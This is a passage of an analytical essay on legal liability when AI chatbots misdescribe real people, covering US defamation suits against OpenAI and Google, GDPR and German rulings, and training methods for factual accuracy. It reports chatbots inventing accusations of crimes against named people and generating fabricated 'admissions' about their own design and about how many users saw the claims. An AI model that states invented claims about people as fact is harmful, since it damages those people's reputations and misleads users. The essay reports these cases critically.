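Cason's first reason was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. Riehl himself did not believe it. Cason relied on the repeated warnings he had seen that ChatGPT could be wrong, but also on what else he knew, although *Walters* is often cited as a ruling about disclaimers. According to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, the lawsuit Riehl had asked about was more recent than ChatGPT's training cutoff, and he knew from experience that the system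 could produce "flat-out fictional responses".

A conference organiser who asks about Ada Brandt may have none of those advantages. If the assistant describes her 2018 article correctly and then invents a remark about race, the answer may not look suspicious. Steyvers and colleagues also found that people overestimate how often models are right. *Walters* is therefore good authority for a case in which a sceptical journalist could quickly check a suspicious answer, but much weaker for the claim that a general warning makes every answer safe.

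The second ground was fault. Walters argued in effect that OpenAI was negligent to release a system it knew could make such mistakes. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that the court rejected this argument because it would amount to strict liability, which makes a company liable for an error however careful it was. Walters might have argued instead that OpenAI skipped a reasonable precaution, but he offered no testimony, documents or expert report to show negligence, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*.

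Cason also held that Walters was a public figure, at least on gun rights, which he discussed on air to a large audience. Walters therefore had to prove actual malice as well, but he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI had reason to think this particular output would probably be false.

The last ground was that Walters hadn't shown any harm. The only person who received the claim didn't believe it and kept it to himself.

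OpenAI had asked the Gwinnett County Superior Court to dismiss the case much earlier. The court refused in January 2024, without giving reasons, in its *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint*, but OpenAI won 16 months later. The more recent rulings against Google come from the same early stage, so Google could still win those cases.

### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, first sued Meta. According to Fortune, he learned in August 2024 that Meta's chatbot had linked him to the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, after a Harley-Davidson dealership posted a screenshot of the claim to attack him. This was better evidence of publication than Walters had, because a third party was using the output against Starbuck. Meta settled in August 2025, before any court ruled on the merits.

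Starbuck sued Google in Delaware that October. The judge's opinion in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026) lists 22 statements that Starbuck says Google's AI tools produced between 14 August and 17 October 2025. Nine concern sexual misconduct, including accusations of rape and of abusing a minor. Four place him at the Capitol riot. Others are claims that he neglected or abused people, lied about military service, violated a restraining order or shot a man in the leg. Starbuck alleges that all the statements are fabricated, and Google doesn't contend that any are true.

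None of the 22 statements is about Starbuck's opinions. The allegation closest to being about his views is an earlier one, that in 2023 Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, falsely tied him to a white supremacist. ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says* reports that a Google spokesperson said most of the allegations were about Bard. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck’s AI Defamation Suit* (2026) also presented Bard's statements as the ones at issue. But Adams treats Bard's statements only as background that might show what Google knew.

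Google moved to dismiss the case, arguing that Starbuck had not adequately alleged publication, actual malice or damages. It assumed for the motion that AI output can be defamatory, so Adams didn't have to decide that. She denied the motion on 24 July 2026. Starbuck may now try to prove his case, but the ruling doesn't establish any of it.

Delaware sets a low bar for surviving a motion to dismiss. A judge must accept the plaintiff's factual allegations, draw reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour, and let the case go on if success is "reasonably conceivable". Adams notes that this standard is closer to possibility than to the "plausibility" that federal courts require. A plaintiff can also allege malice in general terms and needs clear and convincing evidence of it only later.

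#### Who received the statements?

Google objected that Starbuck hadn't identified anyone who received the 22 statements. According to Brittain (2025), Google also told the court that he had deliberately misused its tools to produce them, an argument his lawyer called "victim blaming". Mind Matters (2025) criticises Google for implying that a user who asks the wrong question is to blame for a false answer.

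Starbuck has no defamation claim over a statement that his own prompts produced and nobody else saw, because it was never published. But his prompts don't matter if other people received the same statement in response to ordinary questions.

Starbuck alleged that his children and colleagues had received the statements, and that two strangers had approached him about claims they had got from Google's AI. One asked about assault allegations and the other believed he had been at the riot. Adams found it sufficient for now to identify the recipients in this general way, although Starbuck's lawyer conceded that Starbuck would probably have to find the two strangers later. She also declined to follow *Walters* on whether the recipient believed the claim. In Delaware, it is enough that a recipient would understand the claim as defamatory.

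#### The chatbot's "admissions"

Starbuck also cited output from Google's AI as evidence. He alleged that the AI had generated an admission that it gave false statements about him to 2,843,917 users, and a description of a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google replied that he couldn't rely on this output while calling its AI unreliable about everything else.

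Adams refused to dismiss the allegations. She reasoned that the AI might track what it tells users, understand its own design, and have reported both accurately. She called the theory of deliberate bias "sensational" but thought it wrong to reject it before either side had gathered evidence.

This may be a correct reading of Delaware's pleading rules, but the admissions are very poor evidence. A chatbot normally has no access to records of what it told other people, and it can easily make up a number such as 2,843,917. Training doesn't give it reliable information about its developers' motives either. The ABA Journal quotes another Gemini output that refers to the model's own "dangerous tendency to fabricate information" about Starbuck. If that is true, it is a good reason not to believe the model's other statements about him.

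Soon after Starbuck sued, Volokh called such admissions "red herrings" in Reason (2025). Legal commentators, including Calvert (2026) in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, have remained interested in the theory. If the case goes to trial, engineers' testimony and Google's logs should be far more informative than anything the chatbot generated about itself.

#### Disclaimers and notice

Google argued that its warnings kept reasonable readers from believing the statements and showed that it hadn't acted with malice. Adams didn't reject either argument, but she couldn't tell what the warnings said, how prominent they were or whether the people who read about Starbuck saw them, because the complaint didn't mention the warnings and Google hadn't put them in evidence. In *Walters*, the court had evidence that answered those questions. To rely on a disclaimer, a company will probably need to show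 what a particular user saw.

The most substantial allegation is that Google knew its models were making false statements about Starbuck. He tagged the company and its executives in posts on X in December 2023 and February 2024. A Google employee corresponded with him, then told him she had been unable to help and had resigned. He wrote to Google again on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and its legal department received both letters. The first of the 22 statements came two days after the second letter.

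Neither side gave the court the letters, so Adams didn't know which falsehoods they mentioned. She held that they might have covered the same claims and reached people who could act. If the letters were only about the Capitol riot, they would be much weaker evidence that anyone knew about an invented shooting.

### Keene v. Google

A federal case in Illinois may test the importance of notice more clearly. The plaintiff, James Keene, is an author and television producer who describes himself as a former FBI operative. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that in May 2025 Google's AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence without parole, "according to Wikipedia", and later added that the sentence was for murdering three women. He also alleges that the Wikipedia article contained no such claim. The television series *Black Bird*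 dramatises Keene's efforts to befriend a suspected serial killer in prison, so Google's model may have confused the two men.

In January, Google argued that its disclaimers meant ordinary users wouldn't take AI Overviews as fact (Mealey's *Google*, 2026). In September, Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case proceed because the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared at all. The plaintiff, Keene, counts as a limited public figure and so has to prove actual malice.

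His amended complaint of 14 October concentrates on what Google knew. He says he complained to Google twice in May 2025 and again after 27 June, and that Google privately apologised for an error by its AI. He also alleges that on 15 June 2026 an AI Overview again described him as serving a life sentence without parole. If he can prove this, it would be much better evidence of Google's knowledge than Starbuck's letters, because Google would have acknowledged an error and then published what looks like the same false claim a year later. The lawsuit also covers newer descriptions, such as "former drug-dealing kingpin", which complaints about an invented life sentence wouldn't obviously have warned Google about.

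Neither Keene nor Starbuck has won damages, and both men's cases are still at an early stage. In late 2025, PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* reported, citing The Wall Street Journal, that no US court had awarded damages in a defamation case about a chatbot.

### Whose state of mind counts?

When a newspaper publishes a false story about a public figure, a court can ask what the reporter and editor knew. Adams applied the same principle to Google, so it isn't enough for Starbuck to attribute a state of mind to the company as a whole. Starbuck will eventually have to show that the people responsible for the publication acted with actual malice, but it isn't clear who those people are when the publisher is using a chatbot.

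Crowell & Moring's *Can AI Defame?* says AI companies could argue that a hallucination doesn't result from a human choice, so nobody can have made the false statement knowingly or recklessly. This is persuasive the first time a model says something false about someone. But if it also held after repeated complaints, a public figure could never win a defamation suit, and a company would be safer from liability the less its staff looked at what its model produced.

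The court in *Walters* rightly rejected the argument that the people who released the model acted with actual malice because they knew it would make some false statements. Every newspaper editor knows that next year's editions will contain mistakes, but that isn't actual malice about any one of them. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the Supreme Court required evidence that the publisher had serious doubts about the truth of the statement.

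The argument gets stronger as the known error rate rises. In one AttriBench test, GPT-5.1 named the wrong author for about 60% of the quotes. If a company knew its product was wrong that often on a certain kind of question, and still designed it to answer confidently, a plaintiff could more easily argue that the company had serious doubts about each of those answers. No court in these cases has considered such evidence. The plaintiff would also have to show that the error rate applied to the version and settings in question, which the AttriBench figure doesn't establish.

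Researchers have found signals inside several models that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, so in principle an expert could also testify that a model showed signs of lacking information about the plaintiff when it generated the claim. This could help a private plaintiff prove negligence if the developer could have used the signal to make the model search or abstain but didn't. It wouldn't show that the model had a guilty mind in any sense the law recognises.

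Notice from the subject avoids most of these difficulties. Once Brandt has written to a company that its assistant falsely says she defended racist hiring, and has included her article, an identifiable person at the company knows about the specific claim and has a reason to doubt it. Volokh thinks that continuing to publish false statements after executives and lawyers had actual knowledge of them might be enough for actual malice. In his 2023 article *Large Libel Models?*, he proposed that AI companies block specific falsehoods after receiving such notices.

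A false claim is harder to block in a model than on a website. A newspaper can take down an article, but a model may express the same claim in many ways, and the model's next version may bring it back. Companies can instead block a name entirely. Ars Technica reported in December 2024 that ChatGPT broke off its answers when it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue over a false claim that he had been to prison. Blocking a name stops the false claim, but also every true statement about the person and anyone else with the same name.

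Notices can also be wrong. A politician might demand that a company stop its assistant from attributing a remark to them when a recording shows they made it. If companies became liable whenever they ignored a notice, they would have good reason to delete accurate but unflattering descriptions without checking them. A company that receives a notice should therefore check the evidence. If it then honestly believes the description is true, it shouldn't be found to have acted with actual malice, even if the description turns out to be false.

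The bigger weakness is that notice depends on the subject finding out about the claim. Keene could search for his own name, and a dealership publicly posted the claim about Starbuck, but Brandt may never hear what an assistant told a conference organiser. The negligence standard matters more for her because she wouldn't have to show that anyone at the company knew about the claim.

### Liability and useful but fallible tools

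The case for holding AI companies liable is that the person harmed is usually outside the conversation and can't negotiate for a more careful model, while the company can decide how much to spend on checking. A newspaper couldn't escape liability for falsely accusing someone of a crime by printing "some of our stories are made up" on the front page, and it isn't obvious why a similar disclaimer should protect an AI company.

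The case for protecting companies from liability starts with the fact that every current model makes errors. If every damaging error led to a payout, companies would make their models refuse questions about living people, or at least about people who might sue, and users would lose many accurate answers. Even suits that fail are expensive. Volokh and Bambauer discuss the possibility of a wave of costly litigation, and under Delaware's pleading rules a company may have to exchange evidence with the plaintiff before it can win.

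A comment on *Walters* from the American Enterprise Institute adds that the outcome encourages companies to be open about their products' faults. It cites the instruction in OpenAI's terms to check output for accuracy. This openness is a benefit, because companies would stop warning people if courts treated every warning as an admission of fault. But if a warning were a complete defence, a company could easily publish one and have little legal reason to reduce errors. The comment's stronger point is that Walters also failed to prove fault, which would have defeated his claim even without a warning.

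Requiring fault is a reasonable compromise between these positions, provided that courts take both standards seriously. For private people, courts should ask whether the company omitted a precaution that would have taken little effort relative to the harm. An assistant with web search can check whether words in quotation marks appear on the page it cites, so attributing a disgraceful invented quote to a named person without checking is much harder to excuse than subtly misreading a difficult article. For public figures, the strongest cases should be those in which the same claim kept appearing after the company received a specific, well-supported complaint. The Munich Regional Court has gone further in a preliminary ruling, holding Google directly responsible for false claims in its AI summaries, according to UTS (2026).

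When deciding what a reasonable reader would believe, courts could also give far more weight to a warning about a specific claim than to a general disclaimer under every chat window. For example, a model could note that a claim comes only from a critic's blog post.

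## What other legal protection does the person described have?

Most alternatives to a US defamation suit are also of little use against a harmless error about someone's views. The two main exceptions are EU data protection law, which requires companies to keep personal data accurate, and German law, which protects people from being credited with statements they didn't make.

Suppose an assistant says that Ada Brandt opposes legal rights for AI, a subject she has never discussed. The table shows how she would fare under each law, assuming it applies to her.

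| Route | What she must show | What she can get | Does it cover this claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | The claim is inaccurate personal data about her | Correction or erasure, plus compensation for any damage | Yes on paper, but the main test cases are undecided |
| German right of personality | A false statement that interferes with how she presents herself | An injunction, with penalties for breaking it | Probably, if the assistant says that she said it |
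| English defamation law | Serious harm to her reputation | Damages, an injunction | No |
| UK false attribution | Someone published a work under her name that she didn't write | Damages, an injunction | No, but it could cover an invented essay |
| US false light | Wide publicity that a reasonable person would find highly offensive | Damages | No |
| US publicity rights | Commercial use of her name or voice without consent | Damages, an injunction | Not in an ordinary answer |

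### Accuracy under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identifiable living person. Article 5(1)(d) requires companies to keep such data accurate and take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors. Under Article 16, the right to rectification, people can have inaccurate data about them corrected. Brandt wouldn't have to show that anyone thought worse of her. If the company refused, she could go to court or to a regulator, which can order a correction. Fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

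The law covers guesses about people's opinions too. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the Austrian postal service had used demographic statistics to infer that a man had an affinity with a political party, and the inference offended him. The EU's Court of Justice held that he could claim compensation however minor the damage, but he had to show that the breach had caused some.

Rectification doesn't let people change accurate records of their past. In *Nowak* (2017), the same court said that exam candidates can't use it to correct their wrong answers. By that reasoning, Brandt couldn't make an assistant change an accurate account of what she wrote in 2018, but she could object if it presented the article as her current view.

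A company might argue that an invented claim isn't personal data. Jansen treats this as the harder question in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, and says the answer depends on whether the output appears fictional or factual. A comic story about Brandt might therefore fall outside the law, but an answer to "What does Brandt think about AI rights?" should be covered because it looks factual.

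### noyb's complaints against OpenAI

The Vienna-based privacy organisation noyb has brought two test cases. The first, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2024), concerns a wrong date of birth. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, OpenAI replied that it could not correct such data and could only block certain prompts.

The second, noyb's *Complaint* (2025), is on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian. ChatGPT had falsely described him as a convicted murderer who killed two of his children and tried to kill the third, and had included details that resembled his real life. On its page about the case, noyb says it wants OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune its model. The complaint concerns a false claim about Holmen's actions, but the accuracy principle applies equally to claims about someone's views.

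Both complaints ended up with Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which is the lead regulator for OpenAI because the company set up an Irish subsidiary in 2024. The complaint about the date of birth was still pending in December 2025, and Holmen's was still pending in late November 2026, 20 months after noyb filed it.

In May 2024, European regulators' joint taskforce on ChatGPT wrote that users are likely to believe ChatGPT's output about people, and that warning them about errors is useful but doesn't satisfy the GDPR's accuracy principle. If that view holds, disclaimers will help AI companies much less under the GDPR than they helped OpenAI in *Walters*. But the taskforce's statement isn't a binding decision, and Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) points out that the taskforce offered only "preliminary views".

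According to the same article, little formal enforcement followed. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, the only final decision in Europe about ChatGPT's launch period, but a Rome court annulled it on 18 March 2026. The findings listed in the article concerned training data, transparency, a data breach and age checks, so even that decision would have been little help to Brandt. Informal pressure has achieved more. Within weeks of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI introduced a privacy notice and a way to opt out of training.

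### Correcting a model and correcting a database

An employee can correct a person's date of birth in a database by overwriting one field. A language model instead produces the date from weights that also produce its answers about everyone else, and a wrong date may be a new guess each time. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Tauman Kalai, so there was no single stored mistake to correct.

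Regulators also disagree about whether the weights contain personal data. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in 2024 that they don't, so people's rights apply only to a system's inputs and outputs. That December, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's regulators, took the stricter view that it depends on the model and that developers have to show that extracting personal data from it is very unlikely. On Hamburg's view, OpenAI could comply by stopping ChatGPT from giving the false answer, without changing the weights.

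A company has a few ways to do that, none of them as clean as overwriting a field:

- **Blocking the name**, as ChatGPT did with Brian Hood's, is closer to erasure than to rectification, because the true statements go too.
- **Adding retrieval** gives the model something better to work from. heise online reports that ChatGPT no longer tells the story about Holmen, which noyb attributes to web search. But the weights haven't changed, so the story could come back whenever the model answers without searching.
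- **Further training** changes the weights, but the error may survive in answers to reworded questions, and the training may disturb other answers.

Brandt mostly cares about what the conference organiser reads. A sensible test of rectification would be to ask the question many times, in different words and with search turned off, and see whether the claim returns.

### German courts and invented statements

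German courts recognise a general right of personality, which they derive from the constitution. In *Eppler* (1980), the Federal Constitutional Court said that this right protects people from having statements attributed to them that they never made, if the statements interfere with how they choose to present themselves. The attribution doesn't have to be dishonourable. Erhard Eppler, the politician who brought the case, lost. On the same day, in a case brought by the novelist Heinrich Böll, the court ruled that free speech doesn't protect critics who present their own interpretation of an ambiguous remark as a quotation without saying that it is an interpretation.

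These rulings probably give Brandt her best chance in court. If an assistant says that she "has said she opposes legal rights for AI", it has invented a statement, and she could argue that the statement commits her to a side she deliberately hasn't taken. Her case would be weaker if the assistant said only that she "seems sceptical".

Recent decisions have applied the right to AI output. In LG Hamburg (2025), the city's regional court issued a preliminary order against xAI over a Grok post on X. The post listed organisations that depended heavily on state funding and said Campact, a campaign group, got a large share of its money from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any. Because the claim was disparaging in context, xAI had to provide evidence for it but provided none.

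The court held that xAI had adopted the statement by presenting it on Grok's account, and that it didn't matter that an AI wrote it. Users might give Grok's claims extra weight because Grok describes them as fact-based. xAI risks a penalty of up to €250,000 each time it breaks the order, although the accusation here, receiving public money, is far milder than the ones in *Starbuck*. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)* adds that the court had jurisdiction because the post was in German and aimed at German users, so an American company can't assume that German courts lack jurisdiction over it.

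LG München I (2026) is the fuller ruling. Two related publishing companies sued Google because its AI Overviews answered a search about them with "Yes", followed by accusations of fraud and subscription traps. The accusations apparently came from a mix-up with other businesses, and none of the linked pages made the connection. Google's autocomplete had suggested the word "Betrugsmasche" (scam) for the search.

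Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information and that users could check the links. The court replied that the overview was Google's own statement, with its own wording and structure, and that people are normally liable for a false statement even if a reader could disprove it with more research. It granted most of the injunction on 28 May, and the publishers did not have to prove fault. The publishers had complained twice, so the court did not decide whether Google should have to check an overview only after a complaint.

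None of these claimants was a living person. Individuals should do at least as well, because their right of personality also draws on the constitution's protection of human dignity, and they can use the GDPR, which the Munich court said companies can't. But claims over false attribution don't always succeed. In a copyright case that the German music-rights society GEMA mostly won against OpenAI, the same court dismissed claims that ChatGPT had violated songwriters' personality rights by crediting them with altered lyrics, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025).

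Courts sometimes stop false descriptions that the person described would probably have liked. *Liability for AI* (Eckert, 2026) describes a court ruling in Hamm against a cosmetic surgery clinic whose chatbot gave the clinic's two managing directors specialist titles they didn't hold. The ruling wasn't yet final in June.

### Serious harm and false authorship in the UK

Under the Defamation Act 2013, a statement isn't defamatory in England and Wales unless it has caused or is likely to cause serious harm to the person's reputation. In *Lachaux v Independent Print* (2019), the UK Supreme Court held that claimants must show this from the statement's actual effects as well as its wording. A false report that Brandt opposes AI rights wouldn't meet this test. For a damaging statement, such as that she defended racist hiring, English law favours her more than US law does, because the publisher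 has to prove that the statement is true and she doesn't have to prove fault. But if the only person who read it didn't believe it, as in *Walters*, she would struggle to show serious harm.

In the UK, people also have a right under section 84 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 not to have a literary work falsely attributed to them. The leading example is *Clark v Associated Newspapers* (1998). The *Evening Standard* ran a spoof column called "Alan Clark's Secret Political Diary", with a photograph of Clark, a Conservative politician famous for his real diaries. In the introduction, the newspaper named the journalist Peter Bradshaw as the author and explained that he was imagining what Clark might write. The judge decided that the heading still identified Clark as the author and that the explanation wasn't prominent enough to correct this, and granted him an injunction.

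The right protects against false claims of authorship whether or not the text is insulting, so it could cover a harmless essay headed "Why I Oppose AI Rights, by Ada Brandt". *Clark* also suggests that a small note about AI underneath might not be enough to avoid liability. But the right doesn't cover a paraphrase, because a paraphrase doesn't present the words as Brandt's, and a single invented sentence may be too short to count as a literary work. The section also applies to people who issue copies to the public, and it isn't clear that a reply in one private chat counts as issuing copies to the public. Someone who posted the essay online would be easier to hold liable than the company whose model generated it.

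### False light and publicity rights in the US

Many US states, though not New York, let people sue over publicity that puts them in a false light, even if it isn't defamatory. This could cover misreported opinions, but only if the false impression would be highly offensive to a reasonable person and reaches the public at large. Those requirements rule out the mild claim about Brandt and most private chats.

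Publicity rights govern who can profit from a person's identity. New York's Civil Rights Law bars companies from using a living person's name, picture or voice for advertising or trade without written consent. The person can get an injunction and damages, and a jury may add punitive damages if the company acted knowingly. California has a similar statute. In 2025, the US District Court for the Southern District of New York let two voice-over actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, pursue claims under the New York law against Lovo, a company they accuse of cloning their voices with AI.

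The dispute over Grammarly, a writing assistant, concerns people's views more directly. In August 2025, Grammarly launched Expert Review, a feature for paying customers. According to the journalist Angwin (2026), in *Class Action Complaint*, the tool read a user's draft, displayed "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin", and put her name beside comments such as "Lead with personal stake". Clicking a comment opened a longer suggestion "inspired" by her, which the user could insert into the draft. The other experts included Stephen King and Kara Swisher. Angwin says Grammarly asked none of them, and that she found out from another journalist's article.

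Angwin sued Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, on 11 March 2026, on behalf of a proposed class of hundreds of people. Grammarly has withdrawn the tool, which also used the names of little-known academics, according to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities*. The case is before Judge John Koeltl in New York, according to Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), which lists no ruling.

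Angwin objects partly because the tool credited her with advice she never gave and might disagree with. But her publicity claims don't depend on whether the advice matched her views. Even if Grammarly had predicted her comments perfectly, it would still have used her name to sell a product without her consent.

It is much harder to sue this way over an ordinary answer about someone's opinions, even if users pay for the chatbot, because courts protect the use of names in reporting on matters of public interest. Angwin's complaint quotes *Finger v. Omni* (1990) on what New York's law prohibits, but the family who brought that case lost. A magazine had used their photograph without permission to illustrate an article about fertility, and the court treated this as reporting rather than trade. A company whose assistant tells a user what Brandt thinks about AI rights could make the same argument,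 even if the assistant gets her view wrong, but a company that sold "Ada Brandt's feedback" on students' essays probably couldn't.

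## How could a model be trained to describe people faithfully?

Developers could start with methods that already reduce factual errors. In these methods, a model writes several answers, a checker scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Researchers have mostly tested them on biographies, medical questions and trivia. To apply them to people's views, developers have to decide what counts as a better answer, which their published rules only partly define.

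### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company's models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganised it around five values in October 2026. Two of them are relevant to descriptions of people. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), "honesty and transparency" includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and "care" includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. When a conference organiser asks about Ada Brandt, she is presumably one of those affected.

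Objectivity remains a strong default. *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, says that users can ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model shouldn't guess which one they would like and adopt it. Under this rule, a model would give a campaigner for AI rights and a sceptic the same account of Brandt.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec came closer to addressing the problem. It listed "sharing inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person" as an example of an execution error, alongside wrong medication doses (OpenAI, 2025). It also included a default against misleading third parties and a rule against gratuitous negativity about individuals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found that a broader category, failures originating with the model, has replaced execution errors.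 The newer version's top-level rules put more emphasis on not exposing private personal information, but that doesn't protect someone whose published views a model gets wrong.

Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. That is a serious weakness for this subject, where most cases are difficult. An August 2026 update may be more useful. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) say it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. If a user asks why Brandt opposes legal rights for AI, the model should first say that it has found no evidence that she does.

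OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Spec as a target for training, so current models may not follow a rule just because the Spec contains it. When OpenAI measured compliance with an earlier version, its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. The test prompts covered every part of the Spec that concerns text-only conversations, so we can't infer much from the scores about how faithfully the models describe people.

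Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, includes something like the endorsement test. Anthropic wants Claude to be able to make the strongest case for a position it doesn't hold, in terms that people who hold it would recognise and endorse. Like the ideological Turing test, though, this standard covers how to describe a position but not how to determine which position a particular person holds.

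The system prompts that Anthropic published for its Claude 4 models in 2025 include a more specific rule against writing persuasive content that attributes fictional quotes to real public figures. The rule covers a campaign leaflet with an invented endorsement from a senator, but not a quote that Claude makes up by mistake in a factual answer. Brandt probably isn't a public figure anyway.

xAI also publishes system prompts for Grok. In July 2025 they told Grok to look for sources representing all sides of a controversy, and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. The second instruction might make Grok wary of a hostile columnist's account of Brandt, but it might also make Grok wary of a newspaper interview in which she speaks for herself. Google's policy guidelines for the Gemini app warn against factual errors that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or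 finances. Reputation isn't on that list.

None of these rules defines a faithful paraphrase, and they don't specify when a model should give the date of a view, when it may call someone a moderate, or how much it needs to know about the other people in a comparison. Honesty is a good principle, but nobody can train a model on it until they decide whether "Brandt doubts that AI will ever be conscious" is an honest summary of "I am less sure about the systems still to come."

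### Rewarding supported claims

Much of the later work on training for factual accuracy builds on *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), by Katherine Tian, Eric Mitchell and colleagues. They worked with Llama-2 7B, a small Meta model, and used biographies as one of their two tests. The method had four steps:

1. The model wrote several biographies of the same person.
2. GPT-3.5 split each biography into short claims, such as a birthplace or a job.
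3. A checker compared each claim with Wikipedia. A biography's score was the share of its claims that Wikipedia supported.
4. The researchers paired biographies of the same person and trained the model to make the higher-scoring one more likely relative to the other. This technique is called direct preference optimisation.

The new model's error rate was 58% lower than Llama-2-Chat's (Meta's own chatbot version of Llama 2) on people who weren't in the training set, and 40% lower on medical questions.

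Tian and colleagues also tried a version that didn't need Wikipedia. They turned each claim into a question, asked the model that question many times, and treated the claim as more reliable if the answers agreed. This method also reduced errors, and it is inexpensive. But it is a poor choice for training a model to describe people's views, because it would reinforce any misreading that the model repeats consistently.

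Checking against documents is safer, though Wikipedia will rarely be enough, and the checker needs Brandt's article and interview. It also needs to keep some claims whole. Suppose an answer includes the sentence "If Brandt thinks rights require consciousness, her 2018 article would count against rights for the systems of that time." A program that splits this into short claims could easily produce "Brandt's article counts against AI rights", which drops the condition and makes a careful sentence look false. Dates can be lost in the same way. If a claim about the systems of 2018 is split into "Brandt argued that no AI system is conscious" and "Brandt published an article in 2018", the first part is no longer limited to the systems of that year.

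A more basic flaw is that training with this scoring rule teaches the model to say less. An answer that makes four claims about Brandt, three of them supported by the record, scores 75%, while an answer that says only "Brandt has written about AI consciousness" scores 100%.

### Rewards that allow for "I don't know"

More recent work mostly uses reinforcement learning, in which the model's answers receive a numerical reward. In the simplest version, a correct answer gets 1 and anything else gets 0, which encourages guessing, as most benchmarks do.

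Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, instead scored a correct answer 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. The model writes several answers to each question, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Across four knowledge tests, this reduced hallucinations by 28.9% and improved the researchers' measure of truthfulness by 21.1% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. By the threshold rule, though, a penalty of 1 is far too low for falsely claiming that someone defended racist hiring.

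*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) scored long answers more strictly. An answer earned a reward of 1 if a checker with retrieved documents found no errors in it, and 0 otherwise. With Qwen3 models, this cut the hallucination rate in open-ended writing by 39.3%. The models also learned to abstain on short questions, and gave 44.4% fewer wrong answers on PopQA, a question set that includes many obscure subjects.

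An all-or-nothing reward suits descriptions of people in one respect, since nine accurate sentences about Brandt don't make up for one invented remark about race. But a checker that flags only contradictions will pass "Brandt opposes legal rights for AI", because nothing in her record contradicts it. The checker therefore has to mark a claim about someone's views as wrong unless the person's record supports it.

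A reward can also cover the model's stated confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani and colleagues had a model give an answer together with a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward was:

c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right. If it reports 0.6, its expected reward is 0.6 − (0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36) = 0.36. If it reports 0.95, its expected reward falls to about 0.24, because the penalty for overconfidence is large in the 40% of cases where it is wrong. The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by reporting its true chance of being right. In the experiments, training with this reward improved calibration without reducing accuracy, while ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse. An assistant could use the reported probability to decide whether to answer, search again or abstain.

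None of this deals with vagueness. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that when they rewarded only the accuracy of long answers, models learned to give less detailed or less relevant ones. They then added rewards for detail and relevance. Across six tests, the resulting model's hallucination rate was 23.1 percentage points lower on average, and its answers were 23% more detailed.

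These studies used fairly small models. OpenAI's hallucination rate fell between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra with no drop in accuracy, which suggests that leading developers can reduce guessing too. However, a benchmark score can't show which change in training was responsible.

### Turning endorsement into a reward

The methods so far compare an answer with documents, but a developer could also train on the verdicts of the people described. It would recruit living authors, show each of them several accounts of their own views, and ask which sentences were wrong. It would then train a reward model, a separate model that uses a person's record to predict their verdict on a description. The reward model could score descriptions of people who never took part. Most subjects will never grade a description, so this last step is necessary, but it is also the least certain.

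The nearest working example is the Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind that helps groups find common ground. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. It works as follows:

1. Members of a small group in the UK each write their opinion on a political question.
2. A language model reads the opinions and writes many candidate statements for the whole group.
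3. A reward model, trained on earlier participants' ratings, predicts how far each member would endorse each candidate.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.
5. The members criticise the winning statement, and the system repeats the process with their criticisms.

The experiments involved more than 5,700 people. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided after the discussion.

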